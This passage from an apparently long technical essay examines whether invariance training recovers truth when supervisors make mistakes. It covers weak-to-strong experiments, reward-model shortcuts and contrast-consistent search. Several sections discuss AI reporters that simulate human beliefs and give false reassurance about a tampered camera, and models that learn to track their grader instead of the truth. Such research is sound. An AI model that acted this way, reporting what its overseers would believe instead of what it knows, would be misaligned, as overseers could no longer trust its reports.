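Real supervisors often divide the work. If a historian marks the history answers and a chemist marks the chemistry answers, the model can tell from the text who will mark an answer. It can then fit every label in both environments, and pass the test, by predicting what that marker would say. Assigning answers to supervisors at random prevents this because the text no longer reveals the marker, so the best available prediction is again the vote share.

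One supervisor may also supply most of the labels. Suppose three supervisors are each right 80% of the time, and one provides 90% of the labels. ERM on the pooled labels learns that supervisor's opinion and is right 80% of the time. This resembles Lopez-Paz's example of one enormous source repeating a false claim about the capital of France. IRM rejects the dominant supervisor's opinion, because that opinion predicts the supervisor's own labels better than the others' labels, and returns to the majority vote, which is right 89.6% of the time. But a trainer could get the same improvement from ordinary training by giving each supervisor equal weight.

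### When some supervisors are more reliable

If two supervisors with independent errors are right 90% and 70% of the time, truth fails the exact test for the same reason it failed in history and chemistry. The vote share still passes, because half the answers are true and the errors are symmetric. The vote share is right 80% of the time, whereas following the better supervisor would be right 90%.

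Unequal reliability across environments is a problem even when the strong model cannot imitate the supervisor's errors. Suppose random slips flip 10% of the labels in one environment and 30% in the other, and nothing in an answer predicts which labels are flipped. ERM learns to report truth with 80% confidence, and all its yes-or-no answers are correct. Strict IRM rules out reporting truth because the right confidence is 90% in one environment and 70% in the other. The only rule it allows is to give every answer a probability of 50%.

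Varying the amount of noise did no such harm in Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example. The noise added to the outcome averages zero, so the best weight on the true cause stays at 1 however large the noise is. Label flips behave differently, as Kamath and colleagues point out about the coloured digits. Flips pull the average label towards 50%, and more flips pull it further. A trainer could avoid this problem by collecting numerical scores whose errors average zero.

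A trainer who knows how reliable each supervisor is can also correct for the errors. If "yes" counts as $+1$ and "no" as $-1$, the average mark on true answers is 0.8 in the environment with 10% errors and 0.4 in the one with 30%. Dividing each environment's marks by its average makes both averages 1, so truth passes the invariance test.

The trainer can estimate reliability without any true labels if there are at least three supervisors, they all do better than chance, and their errors are independent. Write $a_i$ for twice supervisor $i$'s accuracy minus 1, and $\rho_{ij}$ for the average product of two supervisors' marks. Then $\rho_{ij} = a_i a_j$, which gives

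$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\rho_{12}\,\rho_{13}}{\rho_{23}}}.$$

For supervisors who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives $a_1 = 0.8$, which corresponds to the first supervisor's true accuracy of 90%. Shared mistakes increase agreement, which makes the supervisors seem more reliable than they are.

### What would useful environments change?

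In the usual applications of invariance, environments change the inputs but not the process that produces the outcome. This variation helps little when the supervisor is fallible, because the supervisor's judgement is the stable process that produces the labels.

Useful environments have to change the causes of the supervisor's errors, so that a rule that reproduces the errors in one environment makes mistakes in another. They also have to keep the link between truth and label fixed, which means that true answers get a "yes" equally often in every environment and so do false ones. Few practical ways of creating environments do both:

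| Difference between environments | Do the causes of error change? | Does truth keep the same link to the labels? |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects, same reviewer | Usually not | Only if the reviewer is equally accurate on each subject |
| Same reviewer, more time per answer | Partly | No, if extra time improves accuracy |
| Same reviewer, with citations hidden | Yes, if citations were misleading the reviewer | Only if accuracy happens to stay the same |
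| Reviewers with different weaknesses | Yes | Only if they are equally accurate |

Good environments make the vote share a better approximation to the truth, but IRM can still rely on the supervisors' opinions because the vote share can predict the labels better than the truth does. Any mistake that occurs in every environment remains. Lopez-Paz acknowledges a similar limit for a single language model that answers a question in different contexts. Its answers may reveal the effects of framing, but exposing errors found throughout its training corpus requires other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

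### The direct translator and the human simulator

Some mistakes are common to all human supervisors, because nobody understands what happened. Christiano and colleagues study this case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

In their story, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It searches through plans, and a network called the predictor forecasts what the security camera would show after each one. Some plans produce reassuring footage only because someone has tampered with the camera. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in its internal state. The developers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on scenes that people can judge with confidence.

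The intended reporter is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator instead reports what a person would conclude from the plan and the predicted video. If people judged every training scene correctly, the two reporters give the same training answers in every environment, so comparing those answers across environments cannot tell the reporters apart.

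Christiano and colleagues test ideas on paper, as a game between a "builder" who proposes a training method and a "breaker" who describes a possible world in which it fails. A single coherent counterexample defeats a proposal, even if the world it describes is unlikely, because they want a method that succeeds however the network works internally. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but the method might still work most of the time.

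In one early proposal, the labels come from a trusted person who secretly tampers with the camera and then records what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer gets these scenes wrong. But a reporter could fit all the new labels by simulating an exceptionally thorough person who checks for every trick a human could think of. It would then fail when the AI uses a trick that depends on physics no human understands. Giving the people AI assistants makes the simulated person better informed, but the reporter would still fail on tricks that depend on something the assisted humans don't know.

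### Penalizing the simulator

Christiano and colleagues also look for a penalty that would favour the direct translator. They propose five, several of which resemble simplicity bias or an invariance objective, and give a counterexample to each:

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A translator needs definitions of human concepts, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor's concepts are alien enough, translating them takes more description than simulating a person |
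| Computation time | A translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | The cost of translation can grow with the predictor, while the cost of simulating a person may not |
| Reliance on late steps of the predictor's computation | The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the video | The predictor may know even earlier what people will believe |
| Compatibility with many predictors | A simulator needs only the video, so it works with almost any predictor | A simulator can recognize its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
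| Inconsistent answers across inputs | Simulated human beliefs can show odd statistical patterns | A simulator can learn to hide the patterns that people check for |

The compatibility penalty almost reverses the invariance principle. The human simulator is the more invariant of the two reporters, since it keeps working when someone replaces the predictor, and the penalty is meant to penalize it for this.

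The penalty on late steps fails in a less obvious way. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will steal it. A reporter under pressure to use as little of the computation as possible can stop there and answer "safe" because people will believe it.

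The consistency penalty is the closest to an invariance test, and Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example. Suppose an innocuous-looking step in a plan leads to tampering 49% of the time and protects the diamond 1% of the time. The footage then looks safe about half the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected if the two are independent.

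A person who doesn't understand the step considers tampering and successful protection equally good explanations of safe-looking footage. The human simulator therefore reports each in about 25% of cases. It reports both in only 0.5%, although two unrelated events at those rates would coincide in about 6%. People could penalize this suspicious pattern without knowing what happened in any individual case.

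To avoid the penalty, a simulator would have to find such patterns and adjust its answers to remove them. Christiano and colleagues think this could still take less computation than translation if the predictor is very large. But they consider the argument far from conclusive, and think it quite possible that some consistency check gives honesty a large advantage. Of the five penalties, this one seems the least thoroughly refuted.

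### Later replies

According to *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, received 197 proposals for its contest and paid out $274,000. It awarded prizes to proposals that survived all the counterexamples it had listed by then, but it had new counterexamples to the winning proposals as well.

One winning idea was to require continuity. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The events in the room hardly change between attempts, so a direct translator's answers should change little too. The human simulator's answer is that the diamond was stolen, until the screen becomes too fast to see and the answer suddenly changes to safe. Penalizing sudden changes would count against the human simulator.

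It is hard to define a small change in the world when the trainer can only measure changes in the predictor's activations. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and inserting the word "not" would change a sentence only slightly but greatly change the world it describes, so a direct translator's answers would also change sharply.

Another proposal trains reporters for a series of gradually more capable predictors and penalizes only the complexity of each change from one reporter to the next. If the reporter for a simple predictor is honest, this penalty is meant to keep it honest as the predictor improves. The Alignment Research Center replies that a predictor may at some point learn a completely new way of predicting. The reporter then has to handle the new method from scratch, and simulating a person may be easier than reporting honestly.

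Some entrants suggested training on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping the model would extrapolate from them to the truth. The model might instead learn to imitate an evaluator who is slightly better than any in the data. Tagging each judgement with the evaluator who made it discourages this, but lets the model learn to imitate each evaluator separately, as it could with the historian and the chemist.

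Others proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agree with one another. This helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. If training favours particular human simulators, they will agree with one another more often and be the ones kept. Christiano and colleagues' practical advice is instead to train a varied set of reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering, because human simulators typically fail by giving false reassurance.

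Ruling out the human simulator may also not be enough. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the name "human simulator" is misleading, because many reporters that don't reason like a human could also answer every training question correctly.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can check its answers about those measurements but not about whether the sun was shining. They call an agent honest if it reports its own beliefs, and robustly capable if it chooses the best possible policy under every distribution shift. They prove that a training method indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluation process, even if every evaluation during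 training is correct.

Adding more environments may not solve this problem, because a simulator, an agent that gives the answers its evaluators would approve, can be optimal in every one of them. A trainer then can't reject it based on its performance. But the theorem shows only that good performance doesn't guarantee that training has avoided the simulator. It doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings.

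Reinforcement learning may make the undesirable outcome more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesizes that training on outcomes leads models to track their grader, because doing so earns a high reward under almost any reward function. The grader's preferences are therefore another proxy that stays useful across tasks. The paper cites earlier work in which models reasoned more about their grader over the course of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3.

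### What can limited data and the model's own biases still do?

Real training uses limited data, so truth can still win within the range of dataset sizes that the description-length theory predicts.

Christiano and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they set labelling errors aside. If a training method favours the direct translator when all the labels are correct, it should still do so when a sufficiently small share are wrong. They call this the margin of error. A reporter that needs 10,000 examples could clearly tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, because its training set would probably contain no errors. For a reporter that needs a billion examples, the corresponding rate is well below one in a billion. The reviewer with the hundred answers got about one in ten wrong, which is far above either rate.

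They suggest several ways to narrow that gap. The trainer can count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better, and can use AI critics to point out where the person might be mistaken. This leaves fewer but more reliable labels.

The trainer can also look for the most harmful labels. If a few wrong labels cause the model to imitate the supervisor, they should have an unusually large influence on its answers in cases where the direct translator and the human simulator would disagree. The trainer can try to trace that influence through the gradients of the loss, then recheck those labels or discard them. This requires some of these cases, but not their correct answers.

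A model with limited data might settle on truth because truth is easier to learn than the supervisors' mistakes. An invariance penalty can work against this. If the supervisors' accuracy varies between environments, the penalty discourages the model from predicting the truth and pushes it towards predicting their verdicts, which match the labels equally well in every environment. A trainer who hopes to benefit from the model's own biases should therefore equalize or correct for the supervisors' reliability before adding the penalty, or leave the penalty out.

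## What happens in weak-to-strong experiments when a proxy is present?

Liu and colleagues ran the weak-to-strong experiment of Burns and colleagues on data with a known proxy, such as the bird photographs whose backgrounds usually match the birds. They varied the share of exceptions (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water) in both the correctly labelled data that trains the supervisor and the unlabelled data that the supervisor then labels for the student. A trainer who can't change the supervisor may still be able to choose the share of exceptions in the unlabelled data.

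### Exceptions in the supervisor's data and in the student's

Liu and colleagues first solve a regression problem. Each example has core features $z$, which determine the correct label, and group features $\xi$, which indicate whether the example belongs to the majority or the minority. If the task is to tell cows from camels, $z$ describes the animal and $\xi$ describes whether its background is typical. The group features average 0 in the majority and $\mu$ in the minority, with noise of variance $\sigma_\xi^2$ in both.

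The supervisor and the student can both represent the correct rule, which uses only $z$. Both can also multiply $z$ by some of the group features, so they can give different predictions for the same animal on different backgrounds. The supervisor would learn not to do this if it had unlimited labels, but it has only $n$ noisy ones, so its rule is partly wrong, with larger errors for backgrounds that were unusual in its training data.

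Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority share in the supervisor's labelled data, $\eta_u$ the share in the unlabelled data, and $\eta_t$ the share in the test. With plenty of unlabelled data, the expected errors approach

$$E_{\text{supervisor}} = p_T + \frac{(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\,\lVert\mu_T\rVert^2}{\sigma_\xi^2},$$

$$E_{\text{student}} = 1+\lVert\Xi\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T + (\eta_t-\eta_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\rVert^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}.$$

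The unit is the label-noise variance times the number of core features per labelled example. The supervisor's dimension $p_T$ is one plus the number of group features it uses. $\mu_T$ and $\mu_S$ are the separations between the groups in the supervisor's and the student's representations, respectively. $\Xi$ measures how much the two models' group features overlap and is zero when those features are unrelated.

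The first term in each formula comes from noise in the supervisor's labels. It is smaller for a student whose group features differ from the supervisor's, because that student can't reproduce the part of the error that depends on the supervisor's group features. The second term comes from mismatched shares. It depends on the mismatch between the supervisor's training data and the test data and, for the student, also on the mismatch between the supervisor's training data and the unlabelled data.

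Take a balanced test, a supervisor of dimension 2, and a squared group separation of 20 times the noise variance:

| Supervisor's minority share | Unlabelled minority share | Student's group features | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Unrelated | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Unrelated | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Unrelated | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Unrelated | 5.2 | 4.2 |
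| 0.4 | 0.4 or 0.1 | Same as the supervisor's | 2.2 | 2.2 |

In the second row, for example, the supervisor's error is $2 + 0.1^2 \times 20 = 2.2$ and the student's is $1 + 0.3^2 \times 20 = 2.8$. The student does worse than its supervisor, and more unlabelled data with the same mix would not help.

A student with unrelated group features can't copy how the supervisor's answers change with the background, so it learns the supervisor's rule for the average background in the unlabelled data. The supervisor's rule is most accurate near the average background of its own training data, so the student inherits larger errors when the two averages are far apart. In the last row, the student can represent everything the supervisor can, and it imitates the supervisor.

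The failure in the second row depends on a simplification in the formulas, which count only the noise within each group as variation in the group features. Mixing two groups with different averages adds variation equal to $\eta(1-\eta)\lVert\mu_T\rVert^2$, which helps the supervisor estimate how much the background should matter. If we include this term and the student's features don't reveal the group, the errors in the second row become about 2.1 for the supervisor and 1.3 for the student. The mismatch still increases the student's error from 1.0, but that error stays below the supervisor's. The image experiments are therefore better evidence of how much the mismatch matters than this example is.

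### Balanced data can make the student worse

Liu and colleagues tested ten pairings of five pretrained image models on four datasets. The table shows the number of pairings in which the student's gain over its supervisor changed in the predicted direction as the minority share of the unlabelled data increased.

| Dataset | Original minority share | Gain rose with a balanced supervisor | Gain fell with a biased supervisor |
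|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ (age and gender of faces) | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 (nine kinds of object and their backgrounds) | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The balanced supervisor was trained on equal numbers of majority and minority examples, and the biased supervisor on the dataset's original mix. With a biased supervisor, the average gain was positive on all four datasets when the unlabelled data had the same imbalance as the supervisor's training data, but it shrank as the unlabelled data became balanced. Accuracy on the worst group followed the same pattern in 22 of 30 comparisons.

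Collecting more examples where the proxy fails helps when the labels are correct, but a biased supervisor is likely to mislabel those examples. For instance, a trainer who sent the reviewer more false but convincing answers would get back more incorrect marks.

Liu and colleagues froze the pretrained features of their vision models and trained only a new classification head. Neither the supervisor nor the student could learn new features or forget old ones, so the experiments show only how weak labels change the weights on existing features. A fully finetuned language model can also learn and forget features, so weak labels may affect it in other ways.

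### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no group labels. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep the unlabelled examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on the supervisor's labels for those examples. They also replace cross-entropy with a loss that is more tolerant of wrong labels:

$$\ell = \frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, $-\ln p$. If the student gives the supervisor's label a probability of only 1%, cross-entropy is 4.6, while the new loss with $q=0.7$ is about 1.4. A label that the student firmly rejects therefore has less influence on training.

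Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 21.14% higher in relative terms than with ordinary weak-to-strong training, so an accuracy of 60%, for example, would rise to about 73%. The relative gains were smaller on BFFHQ (3.81%) and BG-COCO (7.73%). On Waterbirds, the method also did better than the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues.

Training only on confident examples helped most when the supervisor was biased and the unlabelled data were balanced. In that setting on Waterbirds, training on all the examples instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. The confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and the supervisor had labelled nearly all of them correctly. Removing most of the examples that go against the proxy from training therefore improved accuracy on such examples.

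That makes sense if the supervisor gets the exceptions wrong. Removing the ten disputed answers from the reviewer's hundred would leave labels that fit truth and acceptance equally well. But a language model that had already learned to predict the reviewer could also be confident about the disputed answers, and the method would then keep them.

The gains may also be somewhat overstated. Liu and colleagues searched over several values of $q$ and several shares of examples to keep. Where they needed validation data, they took it from the balanced test set, but a trainer with only weak supervision would not have that set's correct labels.

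### Learning which supervisor to trust

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* introduces RAVEN, a method that tries to identify the most reliable of several supervisors. The paper studies supervisors that label unfamiliar data, as when a radiologist reads scans from a different machine. Weak supervision often fails in this setting. When a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs labelled artificially corrupted ones, the student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

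RAVEN usually combines three weak models that differ only in their random seeds. Its training has two stages:

1. The student trains only on examples that all the supervisors label the same way, and every supervisor has equal weight.
2. The student trains on all the examples, using a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions as its target. Training alternates between updating the student and updating the weights.

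With $f_s$ for the student, $f_i$ for supervisor $i$ and $\theta_i$ for that supervisor's weight, the second stage minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}\Big(f_s(x),\ \sum_i \theta_i f_i(x)\Big), \qquad \sum_i \theta_i = 1.$$

The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR) on data that were unfamiliar to the supervisors.

| Task | One supervisor | Three, equal weights | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from new cameras, hospitals and time periods | 1.8% | 10.4% | 16.1% |
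| Sentiment of reviews by new reviewers (Llama, 1B to 8B) | 10.9% | 7.0% | 74.6% |
| US medical exam questions, with supervisors trained on Indian ones (Qwen 0.5B to Meditron-70B) | 17.5% | 3.6% | 19.0% |
| Harmlessness preferences, with supervisors trained on helpfulness (Qwen, 0.5B to 7B) | 21.8% | 40.6% | 58.9% |

RAVEN had the highest PGR on all four tasks, but PGR doesn't show how widely the students' results differed across tasks. On the reviews, the supervisor and the strong model trained on correct labels were only four percentage points apart in accuracy. On the images, RAVEN reached 51.5% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the supervisor and 81.2% for the strong model trained on correct labels. For preferences, the measure is how often GPT-4o preferred the student's replies, so a bias the supervisors share with GPT-4o could look like an improvement.

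Most of the improvement on images came from using several supervisors instead of one. Weighting them equally raised PGR from 1.8% to 10.4%. Starting with the examples on which the supervisors agreed added 0.3 percentage points, and learning the weights added another 5.4.

### Agreement is not invariance

RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, even without access to correct labels. According to the paper, the student first learns roughly the average of the supervisors' predictions. The weight updates then favour the supervisor whose labels get the highest probability from the student. If the average resembles the best supervisor's predictions, that supervisor gets the most weight.

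RAVEN tests for agreement. It doesn't use environment labels or check whether any relation stays the same across environments. Its assumption also fails when the majority shares a mistake.

Suppose three supervisors, A, B and C, mark 100 answers. A and B get the same ten wrong, perhaps because the same style of writing misleads them. Each supervisor also gets five answers wrong that the other two get right. The student has learned to follow the majority and gives the majority's label a probability of 90%.

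| Supervisor | Correct marks | Marks that match the majority | Average loss under the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 95 | 0.22 |
| B | 85 | 95 | 0.22 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 0.43 |

RAVEN would move weight away from C, the most accurate supervisor. The first stage wouldn't help, because it leaves out the ten answers where A and B make the same mistake and C disagrees. If all three supervisors had made the same ten mistakes, the student would have learned them in the first stage as its easiest examples.

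The paper acknowledges that models which differ only in random seed may not capture the diversity of human annotators. The models trained on the same data, so any proxy in that data was available to all of them.

Another experiment used supervisors trained on images from different cameras, hospitals or time periods, which is closer to having a group of reviewers with different weaknesses. RAVEN's average PGR was 10.5%, compared with 5.5% for equal weights and −2.1% for a single supervisor. Learned weights can therefore help when supervisors are trained on different data, although the students still recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

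### When the labels stop fitting the inputs

Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, study a different problem, which they call supervision drift. It occurs when the relation between inputs $x$ and weak labels $y$ changes between two contexts $c$ and $c'$:

$$P(y \mid x, c) \neq P(y \mid x, c').$$

The data come from experiments with CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that suppresses genes by targeting their RNA. Nobody had directly measured how well the tool worked on each of about 252,000 RNA transcripts, so the researchers used the change in each transcript's level between day 2 and day 7 in one human cell line as a weak label. They trained simple linear and tree-based models to predict this label from the transcript's level in a single context.

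The table gives the rank correlation between a linear model's predictions and the labels. The last column uses labels recomputed so that no evaluation transcript contributed to its own label.

| Training and test data | Original labels | Recomputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same cell line, both day 2 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Different cell lines, both day 2 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Same cell line, day 2 then day 7 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

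Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that weak supervision transfers partly between cell lines but not over time. The original labels support that conclusion, but with the recomputed labels, transfer between cell lines fails too. The original label also subtracts each transcript's day-2 response, so the day-2 level gives a model a built-in clue about the label that the day-7 level doesn't.

Every context in these experiments uses the same list of labels, and only the input measurements change. The labelling mechanism therefore doesn't drift, as it would if a reviewer became less careful or started to judge answers by a new standard. The data also contain no correct labels, so we can't tell from the study whether a model learned how well the tool worked or a proxy for it.

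Shoeibi and colleagues suggest comparing how strongly each feature correlates with the weak labels in different contexts, and treating a change as a warning sign. In their data, the correlation was −0.47 on day 2 and almost exactly 0 on day 7. This check is easy to run and needs no correct labels. It would detect a proxy whose relation to the labels changes, but not supervisor imitation.

The study doesn't test IRM or any other invariance objective. Adding a context indicator to the inputs makes no difference, but each model trains in only one context, so it can't learn what the indicator means. An invariance objective with data from both days would probably have to discard the transcript's level, which is essentially the only information these models have.

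### Invariance penalties in reward models

Reward models offer more evidence about invariance penalties in language models. A reward model gives each reply a score $r$, and ordinary training fits the scores to comparisons by human or AI raters. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(r_A-r_B), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Raters often choose the longer or more flattering of two replies, so a reward model can learn length or flattery as a proxy for quality. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduces PRISM, a method that penalizes such proxies. They point out that IRM and group DRO rely on annotations of the spurious attributes, which preference data often lack. PRISM instead measures length and vocabulary with simple rules and uses GPT-4o to rate replies for properties such as sycophancy.

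The training loss for a preferred reply $w$ and a rejected reply $l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-\lambda_1 K(w,l)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,s_j)^2.$$

$K$ is large when the two replies have similar shortcut features. Reaching the same loss then requires a larger reward difference between them, so training puts more emphasis on comparisons that length or flattery can't explain. The second penalty pushes the correlation between the reward and each shortcut feature $s_j$ towards zero.

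These are the accuracies of Llama-3 8B reward models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons from outside the training data:

| Category | Ordinary training | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Hard chat | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 91.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 93.1% |
| Average | 84.7% | 87.8% |

The paper gives the ordinary model's overall score as 83.6%, but its four category scores average 84.7%, so PRISM's gain is 3.1 points instead of 4.2. Another regularized reward model reached 87.0% in the same comparison. PRISM's reward also had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on a second benchmark. These results are better evidence for an invariance penalty than IRM's results on realistic images, but the trainer had to name the shortcuts in advance.

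Proxies are not always easy to name. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate several features, including helpfulness, which most people would want a reward model to track. Decorrelating the reward from such a feature could remove part of the intended concept.

Zero correlation also doesn't prove that a reward model ignores a feature. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that if changing a spurious factor doesn't affect a model's rewards, the rewards must be statistically independent of that factor, but independence doesn't prove that changing the factor has no effect. For example, a model might add a point to long answers about code and subtract a point from long answers about history. With equal numbers of each, length and reward could be uncorrelated overall, even though changing the length of any answer would change its reward.

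Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to debias reward models without having to name the shortcuts. They assume that spurious and non-spurious hidden variables together generate the text, and prove that the non-spurious ones can be recovered even without a stand-in for the spurious ones. They then estimate the non-spurious variables and train the reward model on them. The guarantee depends on their assumptions about how the data are generated, which are hard to check if a rater's mistakes are as closely related to the meaning of an answer as the truth is.

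### Teaching invariance with pairs

A trainer can also specify an invariance through examples. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) adds ties to the preference data, which are pairs of replies that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature, such as a reply and a longer version with the same content. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

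According to their theory, ordinary comparisons encourage reliance on spurious features in two ways. The preferred replies may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may correlate with real quality and get credit for that quality. Both are properties of the data distribution, so collecting more comparisons from the same distribution doesn't help.

If $m$ is the difference in reward between the two replies in a tie, the loss is

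$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The training loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the model gives both options the same reward ($m=0$), and rises to 1.13 when the rewards differ by $m=2$. A tie on which the model is indifferent has no effect on training, so Moya and colleagues choose the ties with the largest differences in reward. Under their assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with $m=4$ should help about eight times as much as one with $m=1$. In their experiments, which include language models, ties selected this way reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number chosen at random.

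*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models with the same tie loss and adds comparisons between replies that differ in quality. Without these comparisons, a model could satisfy every tie by giving all replies the same score.

Ties are promising for weak supervision because they can be correct even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the reviewer tends to accept claims with impressive citations. A trainer can take a claim, add or remove irrelevant citations, and label the two versions a tie. The label is correct whether or not the claim is true, because irrelevant citations don't change its truth. A model that predicts the reviewer's verdict would score the two versions differently, so the ties penalize imitating the reviewer.

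But a trainer can make ties only for weaknesses that someone has noticed, and only if they can change the misleading feature without changing the truth. If the reviewer accepts a false proof because nobody has found the error, there may be no obvious edit to make. Ties about citations would leave that mistake in the labels.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs in a similar way for image classifiers, such as the same digit in two colours. Each training step first makes the internal basis for the network's predictions more similar within each pair, then trains on the ordinary labels. If the network still classifies too many pairs inconsistently, the method shrinks the update from the labels. It needs pairs equal to only about 3% of the training data, and it can work even when the training data contain no exceptions to the proxy.

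### Training across domains, and the missing experiment

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to training with several environments. Its method, DIAL, uses labelled comparisons from one domain and unlabelled examples from another. In one test, a model has to pick the odd one out of five foods. If four of the five are always fruits in the labelled data, the rule "pick the one that isn't a fruit" always gives the right answer there, but it fails when those four are vegetables instead.

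A reward model trained only on the labelled domain often scored no higher on the new domain than the 20% expected from guessing. DIAL learned the intended rule without any labels from the new domain. The test was small, with 100 examples and three training runs, and the labels it used were correct. If a supervisor had marked the wrong food as the odd one out, matching the two domains wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

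As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied IRM directly to weak-to-strong training of language models. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, write that researchers had designed IRM, risk extrapolation and related methods mainly for classification, and had not adapted them to text generation with LoRA, a common and efficient form of finetuning. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* applies IRM to text classification, using training environments that deliberately differ in the strength of the shortcuts, but it doesn't test labels from a weak supervisor.

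A direct test could train several weak language models, each on data with a different proxy, and have them all label the same questions. One student would train with IRM, treating each supervisor's labels as an environment, and another would train with ERM on the pooled labels. Questions that most of the supervisors get wrong would be the most informative. In the idealized model with several supervisors, both students learn the share of supervisors that would accept an answer, so IRM would do better only if limited data or imperfect training favored it.

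## Does requiring consistent answers across prompts find the intended concept?

Training objectives such as IRM compare a model's features with labels, so when the labels come from a fallible supervisor, these objectives tend to favour features that predict the supervisor's verdict. Invariance can also be used without labels. If a model represents whether a claim is true, rewording the claim shouldn't change that representation, so a method can search inside the model for a signal that stays the same across rewordings.

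EleutherAI, an AI research organization, compares requiring consistent answers across prompts to a standard trick in image classification. Cropping a photograph of a cow changes the pixels, but the photograph still shows a cow. Similarly, paraphrasing a statement changes its wording but not its truth. A related requirement is that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values.

The proxy fits the reviewer's labels better than truth does, so dropping the labels removes one of the proxy's advantages. But the method can find truth only if something favors truth over the proxy.

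### How contrast-consistent search works

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known method of this kind. Burns later led the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI. CCS has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
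2. Run the language model on both and record its internal activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements.
4. Train a linear probe to convert each result into a probability that the statement is true.

The third step is needed because the most obvious difference between the two statements is their last word. Suppose one coordinate of the activations gets 5 from a final "Yes" and −5 from a final "No", plus 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The possible values are 6, 4, −4 and −6, so the last word affects the value more than truth does. If "yes" is the right answer to half the questions, the "Yes" statements average 5 and the "No" statements average −5. Subtracting each group's average from its values leaves 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

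With $p^+$ for the probability the probe gives the "Yes" statement and $p^-$ for the "No" statement, the training loss for one question is

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5.

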